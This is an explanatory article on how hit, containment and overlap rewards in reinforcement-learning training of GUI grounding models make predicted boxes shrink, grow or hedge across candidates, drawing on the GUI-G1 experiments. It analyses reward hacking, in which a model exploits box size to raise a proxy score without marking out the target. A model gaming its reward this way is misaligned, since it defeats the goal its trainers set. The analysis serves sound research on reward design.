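# Oversized boxes and hedged predictions under hit-based rewards in visual grounding

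## Visual grounding and how it is trained by reward

Visual grounding is the task of locating the part of an image that a text description refers to. Given a photograph and the words "the dog behind the fence", a grounding model returns the position of that dog. When the image is a screenshot and the target is an interface element, such as a button or link, the task is called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. Since 2025, many developers have trained grounding models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores usually come from simple geometry, such as whether a point lies inside a rectangle or how much two rectangles overlap. Such a score may not constrain the size of a box or the number of guesses, so training may push a model towards boxes that are too large or too small, or towards answers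 that cover several places at once.

Suppose a screenshot of a mail program measures 1,000 by 800 pixels and the instruction is "delete this message". A human annotator has drawn a rectangle, called the target box, around the Delete button. Its top left corner is at (400, 100) and its bottom right corner is at (500, 140), counting pixels from the top left of the screen. The model is a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, and it answers in text. It may write a point, such as "(450, 120)", or the corners of a predicted box, such as "(420, 100, 520, 140)". *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a model in this way. In one example, the input is a phone screenshot and a request for a musician's new album, and the answer is "click (0.49, 0.40)", where the numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height. Some earlier systems had added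 1,000 special vocabulary entries for positions, but the *SeeClick* model writes ordinary digits.

An agent that operates a computer needs visual grounding because its plan has to end in a click at some pixel. Many agents used to read a page's HTML instead and pick an element from the list. Cheng and colleagues point out that such code is often unavailable for iOS and desktop programs, is long, and omits icons and layout. An agent that works from the screenshot alone avoids these problems, but if its grounding is poor, it will press the wrong button even when its plan is right. On the three agent benchmarks Cheng and colleagues tried, better grounding was associated with better task performance.

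The same team built ScreenSpot, a test set of over 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites. It contains 1,272 instructions, by the count in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025), which also writes out the usual score, click accuracy:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[(x_i, y_i) \in B_i\right]$$

Here $(x_i, y_i)$ is the predicted click for test item $i$, $B_i$ is the target box, and the bracket equals 1 if the click lies inside the box and 0 otherwise. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, with 1,581 instructions for professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop. Its targets fill 0.07% of the screenshot on average, against 2.01% in ScreenSpot, so a random click would succeed about once in 1,400 tries, compared with once in 50 on ScreenSpot. The best model available when the test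 was released scored 18.9%.

Some models answer with a box, and Li and colleagues treat the centre of that box as the click, so its width and height do not affect the score.

Click accuracy only approximates whether a click works. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, executed the clicks of three strong models on two live web applications. Of the clicks that missed the target box, about one in five on the first application and one in three on the second still had the intended effect, often because a second link led to the same page. On ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected edition of ScreenSpot, they estimated that click accuracy undercounts working clicks by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. That is about as large as the gaps between the best current models, which score 93 to 96% there.

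Researchers who care about the box as well as the click use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of intersection}}{\text{area of union}}$$

The target box in the mail example measures 100 by 40 pixels, or 4,000 square pixels. The predicted box (420, 100, 520, 140) is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 40 = 3,200 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800, so the IoU is about 0.67. The predicted centre, (470, 120), lies on the button, so the prediction is a success under click accuracy. A box of 20 by 20 pixels in the middle of the button would also be a success, although its IoU is only 400 / 4,000 = 0.1.

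### Learning from a group of attempts

Until 2025, most GUI grounding models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the annotator's exact answer. This takes a lot of data. SeeClick used about 1 million examples, and a later model, OS-Atlas, used 13 million. The training loss also compares text with text, so it doesn't measure whether the click lands on the button, which reinforcement learning can reward directly.

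The algorithm behind most of this work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. In its vocabulary the model in training is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and one sampled output is a rollout. For a single screenshot and instruction, GRPO samples $N$ rollouts from the policy and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

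$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_N)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's advantage. Training raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

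Suppose that the policy makes eight attempts at the Delete button and that the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The formula gives these values:

| Hits out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a hit | Advantage of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

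When all eight attempts miss or all eight hit, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. (The formula gives zero divided by zero in these cases, which implementations treat as zero.) When only one of the eight hits, the update strongly reinforces that attempt.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation also sets the size of the whole group's update. It is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group, so a unanimous group is wasted. They give the probability that a group of size $G$ is unanimous as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of success. With eight rollouts, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted on a target that the policy hits half the time, compared with 66% on a target that it hits 5% of the time.

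Small targets make this a practical problem in GUI grounding. *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes early training in which wrong predictions all receive zero reward, so the gradient provides little learning signal. One remedy is to select the training examples. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for mathematical reasoning, recommends drawing extra prompts during training and discarding those whose rollouts are all right or all wrong.

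An overlap reward is equal to or based on the IoU. Eight boxes whose centres all lie on the button will usually have eight different IoU values, so the group still contains better and worse attempts. A centre-hit reward scores all eight the same, so if they share one centre and differ only in width, the scores contain no information about width.

### The first reward-trained GUI models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training relied heavily on rule-based rewards. A maths answer, for example, earns the reward only if it matches the reference. *DeepSeekMath* had scored rollouts with a learned reward model. *DAPO* uses a rule instead, citing the tendency of policies to exploit such models. Rule-based rewards also suit GUI grounding, because the data already include the target box and a program can compare coordinates with it using very little computation.

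Three systems made the transfer within about a month. *UI-R1* (2025), released as a preprint in March, used only about 130 training examples, all from mobile phones. Its model writes out its reasoning, then an action type such as "click" or "scroll", then a click point. In the conference version of *UI-R1*, Lu, Chai and colleagues (2026) define the reward as a sum of three parts: one for the right action type, one for the right format, and one that equals 1 if the point lies in the target box. They chose the point reward over IoU, which was common in work on photographs, because an agent has to perform the right action and outlining the element is secondary. When they replaced the point reward with one that equals 1 if the IoU is above 0.5, grounding on ScreenSpot got worse.

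In *GUI-R1*, which followed in April, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to return an action, a point and any text to type, and they also gave a reward of 1 for a point inside the target box. Before training, they sampled ten answers per example from an existing model and removed every example that it always or never solved. That left about 140,000 examples with simple instructions and 1,500 with complex ones. They trained on all the complex examples and a random 1,500 of the simple ones. On the web and desktop parts of ScreenSpot, their smaller model reached 80.1%, against 63.6% for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. This comparison isolates the effect of the training method better than most in this literature, because other studies tend to change the data and prompts along with the algorithm.

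InfiGUI-R1, also from April, added overlap. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiGUI-R1*, define a point reward like the other two and a box reward based on the IoU:

$$R_{\text{bbox}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{IoU}}{0.7}\right)$$

The shifted box in the mail example, with its IoU of 0.67, would earn 0.95, and any box with an IoU of 0.7 or more earns the full 1, so the model is not penalized for small deviations. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per example and trained with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a method related to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that this comparison equals subtracting the group mean, up to a constant factor. As with GRPO, the model learns nothing from an example when all its rollouts receive the same reward.

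UI-R1 and GUI-R1 output a point, so they have no box whose size could drift. InfiGUI-R1 is less clear. Its prompt for screenshots, as reproduced in *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, May 2025), specifies a point, and its box reward presumably served the training data that requires boxes, such as photographs for object detection. *GUI-G1* itself has its model output a box and applies the hit test to the box's centre, so the test does not constrain the box's size.

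All four teams trained versions of the same small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. Their results, in percent, now belong to the history of the field:

| Model | First released | Reward for position | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1-3B | March 2025 | hit | 83.3 | 17.8 | Lu and colleagues |
| GUI-R1-3B | April 2025 | hit | 85.0 | 28.6 | Lu and colleagues |
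| InfiGUI-R1-3B | April 2025 | hit and overlap | 87.5 | 35.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| GUI-G1-3B | May 2025 | hit, overlap and box size | 90.3 | 37.1 | Zhou and colleagues |

The rows are poor evidence about which reward is best, because the amount of training data ranges from 136 examples to 32,000 and the reported baseline scores differ. Lu and colleagues put the untrained base model at 11.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while Liu and colleagues list it at 23.9%. Newer systems score well above these numbers on ScreenSpot-Pro, the harder test. A 3-billion-parameter model in *GUI-C$^2$* (2026) reached 46.4%, and the 9-billion-parameter model of *Seg2Click* (2026) reached 55.2%, with 92.1% on ScreenSpot. According to Yuan and colleagues, rewarding a point inside the box is still standard practice.

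### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a measurable score that training uses in place of the designer's goal. In GUI grounding, the goal is clicks that carry out the instruction, but the proxy reward is based on comparing the model's predicted coordinates with one annotated rectangle.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the intended goal. In an application that needs the box, a grounding model would be reward hacking if it earned full reward with boxes that no longer mark out the element.

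The last condition matters because a wrongly sized box doesn't affect an agent that only clicks its centre. Zhou and colleagues use the term more loosely than the formal definitions do, applying it when training on one measure improves that measure at the expense of another. For example, their centre-hit reward made boxes smaller, and their overlap reward made them larger.

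## Which box size each reward favours

Much of this drift is predictable from the reward formulas. Training can correct a feature of the box only if that feature affects the score. If the score doesn't depend on box size, size can drift, and if only large boxes lose reward, boxes will tend to shrink. The numbers below are illustrations calculated from the reward definitions, not measurements from the cited papers.

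Write $P$ for the predicted box, $B$ for the target box, $c(\cdot)$ for a box's centre and $|\cdot|$ for area. The four rewards are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{hit}} &= \mathbf{1}[\,c(P) \in B\,] \\
R_{\text{contain}} &= \mathbf{1}[\,B \subseteq P\,] \quad \text{or, more weakly,} \quad \mathbf{1}[\,c(B) \in P\,] \\
R_{\text{IoU}} &= |P \cap B| \,/\, |P \cup B| \\
R_{0.5} &= \mathbf{1}[\,\text{IoU}(P,B) > 0.5\,]
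\end{aligned}
$$

### Prediction in target and target in prediction

The centre-hit and containment rewards test opposite relations. A centre hit requires part of the prediction to be in the target, while containment requires the target, or its centre, to be in the prediction. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), a catalogue of flaws in evaluation scores, describes both tests for object detectors. It warns that a detector can pass the test for the target's centre by drawing very large boxes. The centre-hit test instead favours large targets, because they are easier to hit.

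A single training reward can use both relations. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a model that can inspect crops of a screenshot at higher resolution before it clicks. The final click must lie inside the target box, while part of the score for a crop depends on whether it contains the target's centre. Because a crop, unlike a click, has a size, the model can earn this part of the score with a broad one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and use a separate overlap term to encourage tighter crops.

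### Centre hit: only the middle counts

The centre-hit reward depends only on where the box's centre lies. In the mail example, where the Delete button spans 400 to 500 pixels horizontally, a 900 by 240 pixel box centred on the button scores 1, although its area is 54 times the button's.

If the model chose a centre and a size separately, this reward would put no pressure on size at all. But it writes corners, usually the top left one first, and an error in one corner moves the centre. Let the left edge be exactly right, at 400, and let the width $w$ vary. The centre is then at $400 + w/2$, which lies on the button whenever

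$$400 + \frac{w}{2} \le 500, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w \le 200.$$

The right edge can therefore be up to 100 pixels too far out without the box losing reward, and beyond that the box misses. The box can be too narrow by any amount, because even a sliver at the button's left edge still has its centre on the button.

In an example with eight rollouts, every box has the correct left edge, and the widths are 40, 60, 80, 100, 100, 140, 180 and 240 pixels. The first seven hit and the last one misses. Under GRPO, each hit has an advantage of +0.38 and the miss has one of −2.65, so the update mainly makes the 240-pixel box less likely. All eight boxes average 117.5 pixels wide and the seven hits average 100, so the average width would shrink by 15% if training removed the miss and kept the hits in the same proportions. The 40-pixel box, which is much too narrow, gets the same advantage as the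 two correct ones.

This pressure to shrink ends once every sampled box is narrower than 200 pixels, because all eight then score 1 and the update is zero. After that, the reward neither shrinks the boxes further nor restores their size.

Which widths score a hit also depends on the left edge. If the left edge is 30 pixels too far out, at 370, the centre falls inside the target for widths from 60 to 260, so very narrow boxes now miss too. If the errors in the two edges were independent, symmetric and unrelated to the box's width, the average width would have no effect on the hit rate. Smaller boxes have an advantage when large boxes also have less accurate centres, which is plausible for a model that sets one corner and then misjudges the extent. Zhou and colleagues explain the shrinkage they observed in a related way, saying that GRPO selects the smaller boxes in a group because they better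 capture the core of the target.

Some models avoid the link between corner errors and hits by writing a click and a box separately. Pei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaZoom-GUI*, define the reward for such a model as

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{point}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{bbox}}, \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Here the hit test applies to the click and the IoU to the box, and both terms also include a check of the output format. Box size doesn't affect whether the click hits, but a small predicted box triggers a second look at an enlarged part of the screenshot. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this second look raised click accuracy from 61.6% to 70.6%. If the model had learned to draw oversized boxes, it would have skipped some of these second looks.

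### Containment: a larger box never scores less

If a box contains the target, so does every larger box around it:

$$P \subseteq P' \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{contain}}(P) \le R_{\text{contain}}(P').$$

The same holds if the reward is the share of the target that the prediction covers, $|P \cap B| / |B|$. A box around the whole screenshot scores 1 on every example, so a policy could earn the maximum reward without using the instruction or the image.

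Researchers have long known about this bias in evaluation. The first segmentation contest of PASCAL VOC, a standard image-recognition benchmark, scored entries by the covered share in 2007. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) lists that measure as biased towards larger predictions. The contest later switched to IoU.

Boxes need not grow to fill the whole screen. Under GRPO, they stop growing when every rollout in a group contains the target, because the rewards are then equal and every advantage is zero. Their final size depends on how large the model's location errors are, so a model that often looks in the wrong place will need much larger boxes than one that is usually close.

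A reward can also favour containment without an explicit geometric term. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to locate places in geospatial images without annotated boxes. The reward is a verifier's judgement of whether the predicted region shows what the query describes. Larger regions are more likely to include something relevant, so this reward can favour oversized boxes. With the verifier alone, 65.9% of test predictions reached an IoU of 0.5. With an added penalty on area, 71.3% did. The gain is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because accuracy doesn't measure box size.

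Containment is a sensible reward when the box size is fixed, because the model can then earn it only by moving the box. *FineRS* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to drone images with very small objects. Its first model picks a region of 256 by 256 pixels, about 3% of the image it receives, and a second model searches inside. The first model earns one reward if the region covers the object and another for the region's size. Removing the size reward lowered the average IoU of the final object outlines from 55.1% to 51.0%, and removing the coverage reward instead lowered it to 50.1%.

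In some applications, users want a box that is slightly too large. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) deals with railway signals, where cutting off part of the signal may be worse than including some background. Its method uses the detector's past errors to calculate a margin to add around each predicted box, so that the enlarged box contains the whole true box at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. A reward based only on containment does not limit the margin in this way, because it does not penalise extra area.

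### Overlap: equal pixel errors cost different amounts

IoU depends on all four box coordinates and reaches 1 only when the predicted and target boxes coincide, so if the model can locate the target exactly, only one box maximises an overlap reward. The reward's bias in box size appears when the model makes errors.

Let the predicted box match the button except for its right edge. If that edge is 50 pixels too far out, the box is 150 pixels wide and contains the whole button. If it is 50 pixels too far in, the box is 50 pixels wide and covers half of it. The heights match and cancel, which leaves

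$$\text{IoU}_{\text{out}} = \frac{100}{150} \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{in}} = \frac{50}{100} = 0.50.$$

*CT organ segmentation using GPU data augmentation, unsupervised labels and IOU loss* (2018) shows that IoU loss is always lower for adding extra area than for leaving out the same amount of the target. For a target of area $N$ and an error of area $\epsilon$, the loss is $\epsilon/(N+\epsilon)$ if the prediction adds that area and $\epsilon/N$ if it leaves it out. On the 100-pixel button, adding 50 pixels gives a loss of 0.33, while leaving out 50 gives 0.50. This asymmetry matters when errors are large compared with the target. For a 10-pixel error, the losses are 0.091 and 0.100, and the paper concludes that IoU balances the two kinds of error reasonably well once a model is accurate.

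This is consistent with the symmetry of IoU, which stays the same if the prediction and the target swap places, because that symmetry concerns ratios. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues list IoU as having no preference for larger or smaller predictions because of this symmetry. When one box lies inside the other, the IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger, so a box of twice the target's area and a box of half its area both score 0.5. A model that errs by equal ratios in both directions therefore has no reason to enlarge its boxes, while one that errs by equal numbers of pixels does. Grounding models write coordinates, so pixel errors seem the more natural assumption, although real errors are probably a mixture. The gap between the scores of oversized and undersized boxes also widens in two dimensions. A box that is 50% too wide and 50% too tall scores 0.44, and one that is 50% too narrow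 and 50% too short scores 0.25.

### A threshold on overlap

Some rewards turn IoU into a pass or fail, most often with a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, a box that contains the target passes if its area is less than twice the target's, and a box inside the target passes if it fills more than half of it. Between these limits, size doesn't affect the reward. A concentric box with the same proportions as the 100 by 40 pixel button can grow to about 141 by 57 pixels or shrink to about 71 by 28. Its width can be about 41 pixels too large but only 29 too small, so the tolerance again favours large boxes.

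The capped reward in InfiGUI-R1 is flat over a narrower range of box sizes. It reaches its maximum at an IoU of 0.7, so a box containing the target earns full reward at up to 1.43 times the target's area.

*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared several position rewards on the same base model with the same number of training steps. When the model predicted boxes, click accuracy on ScreenSpot was 79.9% with the 0.5 threshold and 81.6% with continuous IoU. When it predicted points, which have no size, accuracy was 82.7% with a reward for landing within 80 pixels of the target's centre and 83.4% with a reward for landing inside the target box. These differences of a few percentage points are evidence about which reward trains more accurate clicking, but they reveal little about how large the predicted boxes became.

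### An uncertain location

So far, the model has located the target roughly but misjudged an edge. A model can also draw a box of the right length in slightly the wrong place. A one-dimensional version of the problem isolates this case. The target is a segment of length 1, and the model draws a segment of length $w$. The centre of the model's segment misses the target's centre by an error $e$, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The model can control $w$ but not $e$.

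For lengths from 1 to 3, the IoU is

$$\text{IoU}(w, e) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{w} & \text{if } |e| \le \dfrac{w-1}{2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{w+1-2|e|}{w+1+2|e|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line applies when the prediction contains the target and the second when it only overlaps it. Averaging over all errors gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IoU}] = \frac{w-1}{2w} + (w+1)\ln\frac{w+3}{2w} - \frac{3-w}{2}.$$

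The expected IoU is $2\ln 2 - 1 \approx 0.39$ at the right length, $w = 1$, and peaks at about 0.43, near $w = 1.6$. A segment of length 1.6 has an IoU of 0.63 instead of 1 when its centre is right, but 0.24 instead of 0.11 when its centre is off by 0.8. With errors this large, the gains outweigh the losses on average, so the best length is about 60% too long.

The same set-up shows how the other rewards behave. These are the expected rewards for segments of different lengths:

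| Reward | $w = 0.6$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 1.6$ | $w = 1.9$ | $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre hit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contains the target's centre | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Contains the whole target | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| IoU | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| IoU above 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0 |

The centre-hit row is flat because the error here does not depend on the box's length. Both containment rows climb to 1. Continuous IoU rises gently and then falls. Thresholded IoU favours longer boxes more strongly than continuous IoU does, up to just below twice the target's length, where the reward drops to zero. A policy trained on it would have an incentive to stay near that limit, although variation between its samples would keep it some distance away.

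How much of this carries over to real models depends on the size of the error relative to the target. If the error in the example never exceeds 0.2, the best length is only about 3% too long, and choosing it raises the expected IoU by about 0.001. An error of up to 20 pixels is a fifth of the Delete button's width but the full width of a 20-pixel icon, so the model has almost no incentive to enlarge its box around the button but a substantial incentive to enlarge it around the icon. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) points out that scaling both boxes by the same factor leaves IoU unchanged, but detectors' location errors grow relative to object size as objects get smaller. Overlap rewards should therefore cause the most oversizing on small targets, which are typical in professional software.

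Predicted boxes that don't touch the target add to the effect. *Distance-IoU Loss* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies detectors that learn by following the gradient of an overlap score. Plain IoU gives no gradient when the boxes are apart. An earlier fix, generalized IoU, adds a penalty for the empty space between them. In the paper's simulations, generalized IoU first enlarged the predicted box until it reached the target, then shrank it to fit.

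Reinforcement learning has no such penalty, but sampling can produce a similar first step. Suppose all eight rollouts place their centres 40 pixels to the right of a 20-pixel icon, with the correct height. Seven boxes are 20 pixels wide, miss the icon and score 0. The eighth is 100 pixels wide, contains the icon and scores 0.2. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the eighth box gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a perfect box would get if the other seven scored 0. Under RLOO, which skips the division, it would get a fifth of the perfect box's advantage.

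Uncertainty does not always favour a larger box under overlap, however. The model may know where an element is but not how far it extends. Annotators may draw the target box around an icon alone, or around the icon and its text label. Let the icon have area 1 and the label area $\mu$, and let $p$ be the probability that the target box includes the label. The larger box then beats the smaller one in expected IoU by

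$$(2p - 1)\,\frac{\mu}{1+\mu},$$

which is positive only if $p > 0.5$. The model should include the label if annotators usually do, and leave it out otherwise. Compared with the average target, its box will be too large in the first case and too small in the second.

Researchers in medical imaging have found the same pattern with soft Dice, a measure closely related to IoU that works with pixel probabilities. *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias* (2019) showed that even a perfect algorithm would over- or underestimate the volume of an uncertain region, most of all when the uncertainty is 50%. *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias* (2022) confirmed such biases on four medical tasks, from wisdom teeth in dental X-rays to stroke damage in brain scans. So overlap rewards favour large boxes when the location is uncertain, but they favour the likelier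 outline when the extent is uncertain.

### Two candidate buttons

Hedging means covering several possible locations instead of committing to one. The mail program might have two Delete buttons in the same row, each 100 by 40 pixels, with one spanning 400 to 500 pixels horizontally and the other 700 to 800. Given the instruction, the first has a 60% probability of being the target and the second has a 40% probability.

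A model that boxes the first button exactly earns an expected reward of 0.6 under all four rules. A single box over both buttons, from 400 to 800, does better only under containment, where it earns 1 because it always contains the target. Its centre, at 600, lies in the gap between the buttons, so it never earns a centre hit. Its area is four times a button's, so its IoU is 0.25 whichever button is correct, which is below the 0.5 threshold.

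Under the other rewards, the model does best by always choosing the likelier button, which gives an expected reward of 0.6. If it picked each button as often as that button is correct, its expected reward would be 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Centre-hit training therefore discourages the model from clicking between the two buttons and from showing any doubt about which one is correct.

The overlap result does not depend on the width of the gap. Take two separate candidates of equal area, set that area to 1, and let each be the target with probability ½. A prediction covers a share $a$ of the first and a share $b$ of the second. Its own area is at least $a + b$, so its union with the first candidate has an area of at least $1 + b$, and its union with the second at least $1 + a$. Hence

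$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IoU}] \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{1+b} + \frac{b}{1+a}\right).$$

The bracket is at most 1, which is equivalent to $a^2 + b^2 - ab \le 1$ after multiplying out. If $a$ is the larger share, the left side equals $a^2 - b(a-b)$, which is at most $a^2$ and therefore at most 1. The expected IoU therefore can't exceed ½, and a box drawn exactly around one button has an expected IoU of ½. A box covering both buttons can match this if they touch and the box fits them exactly, but any gap between them brings its expected IoU below ½.

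An overlap reward therefore favours a somewhat larger box when the possible positions form a continuous range, as in the one-dimensional example, but not a box that spans two distinct elements. The proof assumes a single prediction. If the model may output several boxes and only the best one counts, it can cover each button with a separate box, so the gap between them doesn't lower its reward.

The predictions for a single box are:

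| Reward | What the score leaves free | Predicted drift |
|---|---|---|
| Centre hit | Width and height around a given centre | Smaller while large boxes cause more misses, then no pressure |
| Containment | Any size once the target is inside | Larger until every sampled box contains the target; hedging across separate candidates |
| Overlap (IoU) | Nothing if the location is known; otherwise extra size can offset location errors | Larger, mainly for small or poorly located targets; no hedging across separate candidates |
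| IoU above 0.5 | For nested boxes, any area between half and twice the target's | Larger, up to just under twice the target's area |

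## The GUI-G1 experiments on hit and overlap rewards

The reward formulas imply that a model's boxes will shrink under a centre-hit reward and, while its predicted location is uncertain, grow under an overlap reward. Zhou and colleagues observed both effects in *GUI-G1*, which they released in May 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. They trained one model under different rewards and tracked the size of its boxes, so their study is more informative on this point than comparisons of finished systems.

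### Set-up and measure of box size

Zhou and colleagues trained all parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight rollouts per example. They drew 300 random examples each from mobile apps, web pages and desktop programs. During training, they measured click accuracy, IoU and box size on ScreenSpot.

The GUI-G1 experiments left out the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Such a penalty pulls the model back towards its original outputs, even in aspects that don't affect the reward. Without it, box size can drift freely when it doesn't affect the reward.

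Their measure of relative box size is

$$\lambda = \frac{w + h}{W + H},$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the predicted box and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. For a box that fits the Delete button in the mail example, $\lambda$ is 140 / 1,800, or about 0.078. The measure adds side lengths, so doubling both sides of a box doubles $\lambda$ but quadruples the area. A strip of 130 by 10 pixels has the same $\lambda$ as the button, with only a third of its area.

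Because $\lambda$ measures the size of the box relative to the screenshot, a rising curve means the boxes grew. It does not show whether they became too large, because $\lambda$ does not account for the size of the targets.

### Opposite drifts

Zhou and colleagues report these changes over the course of training:

| Reward | Box size | Click accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre hit | Smaller | Higher | Lower, late in training |
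| Overlap (continuous IoU) | Larger | Lower | Higher |

GUI-G1 plots the curves and lists the directions of change, but does not state how large the changes were. It also shows predicted boxes on two screenshots. The model trained on centre hits predicted boxes smaller than the target, and the model trained on overlap predicted significantly larger ones.

Adding the two rewards together did not reliably solve the problem, because one of them could still dominate training. GUI-G1 then added a third reward for box size, which improved both accuracy and IoU.

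In the paper's abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that rewards based on hits or box area "allow models to exploit box size". This covers two opposite drifts in box size. The oversized boxes came from the overlap reward, which is what "box area" refers to. The study did not find oversized boxes under the centre-hit reward, although a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that it did.

The effect of each drift also depends on how the box is used. The centre-hit run improved an agent that clicks the centre of the box, since more of its clicks landed on the target, while the overlap run made the same agent worse. An application that needs the outline of the element, such as one that highlights it for a user, would do better with the overlap run and worse with the centre-hit run.

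### Why training selected different boxes

Zhou and colleagues attribute both drifts to the way GRPO selects among sampled boxes of different sizes. They say the centre-hit reward favours smaller boxes because these better capture the core of the target, while the overlap reward favours larger boxes because these overlap the target more.

Selection within the group is part of the explanation, since GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts. But the centre-hit reward can favour small boxes only if they hit more often than large ones, because it doesn't measure how well a box captures the core of the target. The corner errors described above would produce this difference in hit rate by putting the centres of very wide boxes off the target.

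Suppose that four rollouts for the Delete button have the correct height and left edge but different widths. The button is 100 pixels wide and spans 400 to 500. The last three columns give each box's GRPO advantage under a centre-hit reward, an overlap reward and the sum of the two:

| Width | Centre | IoU | Advantage, centre hit | Advantage, overlap | Advantage, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 415 (hit) | 0.30 | +0.58 | −1.36 | +0.18 |
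| 60 | 430 (hit) | 0.60 | +0.58 | +1.13 | +0.80 |
| 180 | 490 (hit) | 0.56 | +0.58 | +0.76 | +0.71 |
| 250 | 525 (miss) | 0.40 | −1.73 | −0.53 | −1.68 |

The centre-hit reward discourages only the widest box, while the overlap reward discourages the narrowest one most. Multiplying each of the four widths by its advantage and adding the results gives about −277 for centre hit and +31 for overlap, so centre hit pushes the average width down and overlap pushes it up. The average is already too wide at 130 pixels, and the overlap reward increases it further. The widths were chosen to show this effect, and overlap could also push the average down for a different group of boxes.

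Zhou and colleagues saw IoU fall later in training, and this timing is consistent with corner errors. Removing the widest boxes at first brings the average closer to the target, which should not hurt IoU. Further shrinking should lower IoU only once boxes become smaller than their targets.

Corner errors explain less well why the boxes kept shrinking for so long, because the pressure to shrink from each target ends once all eight boxes hit it. The paper does not test an explanation, but small or difficult targets, which some boxes still missed, may have kept up that pressure. The effect may then have spread to easier targets, because the same parameters produce every box. With no penalty for drift, nothing would have restored the original size.

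The explanation for the overlap reward is also incomplete. Once a box covers the target, enlarging it further raises the expected reward only if the location is uncertain, as in the one-dimensional example above. If errors in that example are spread evenly up to half the target's length, every predicted centre lands on the target, and the best box is about 17% longer than the target. A box that is far too large therefore suggests larger location errors, such as those on a small icon that the model often misses. Separate results for small and large targets would test this, but Zhou and colleagues report one curve for all of ScreenSpot.

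The example also suggests how an overlap reward can lower click accuracy. The 250-pixel box misses but has a higher IoU than the 30-pixel box, which hits. Training on overlap therefore discourages the successful click more strongly than the failed one.

When the two rewards are added, the centre-hit reward dominates in this group because the gap between a hit and a miss is larger than the differences in IoU. Without the 250-pixel box, every rollout would hit, and only the overlap reward would distinguish between them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small differences in IoU would then produce advantages of the usual size. Which reward dominates can therefore vary from target to target, depending on how often the model hits. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found the sum hard to balance, although they do not analyse it this way.

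A further experiment could test whether corner errors, rather than other causes, make the boxes shrink. If they do, the right and bottom edges should move more than the left and top ones, because the model writes the top left corner first. The boxes should also shrink much less if the model writes a centre, a width and a height instead, because an error in the width would no longer move the centre.

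### How strong the evidence is

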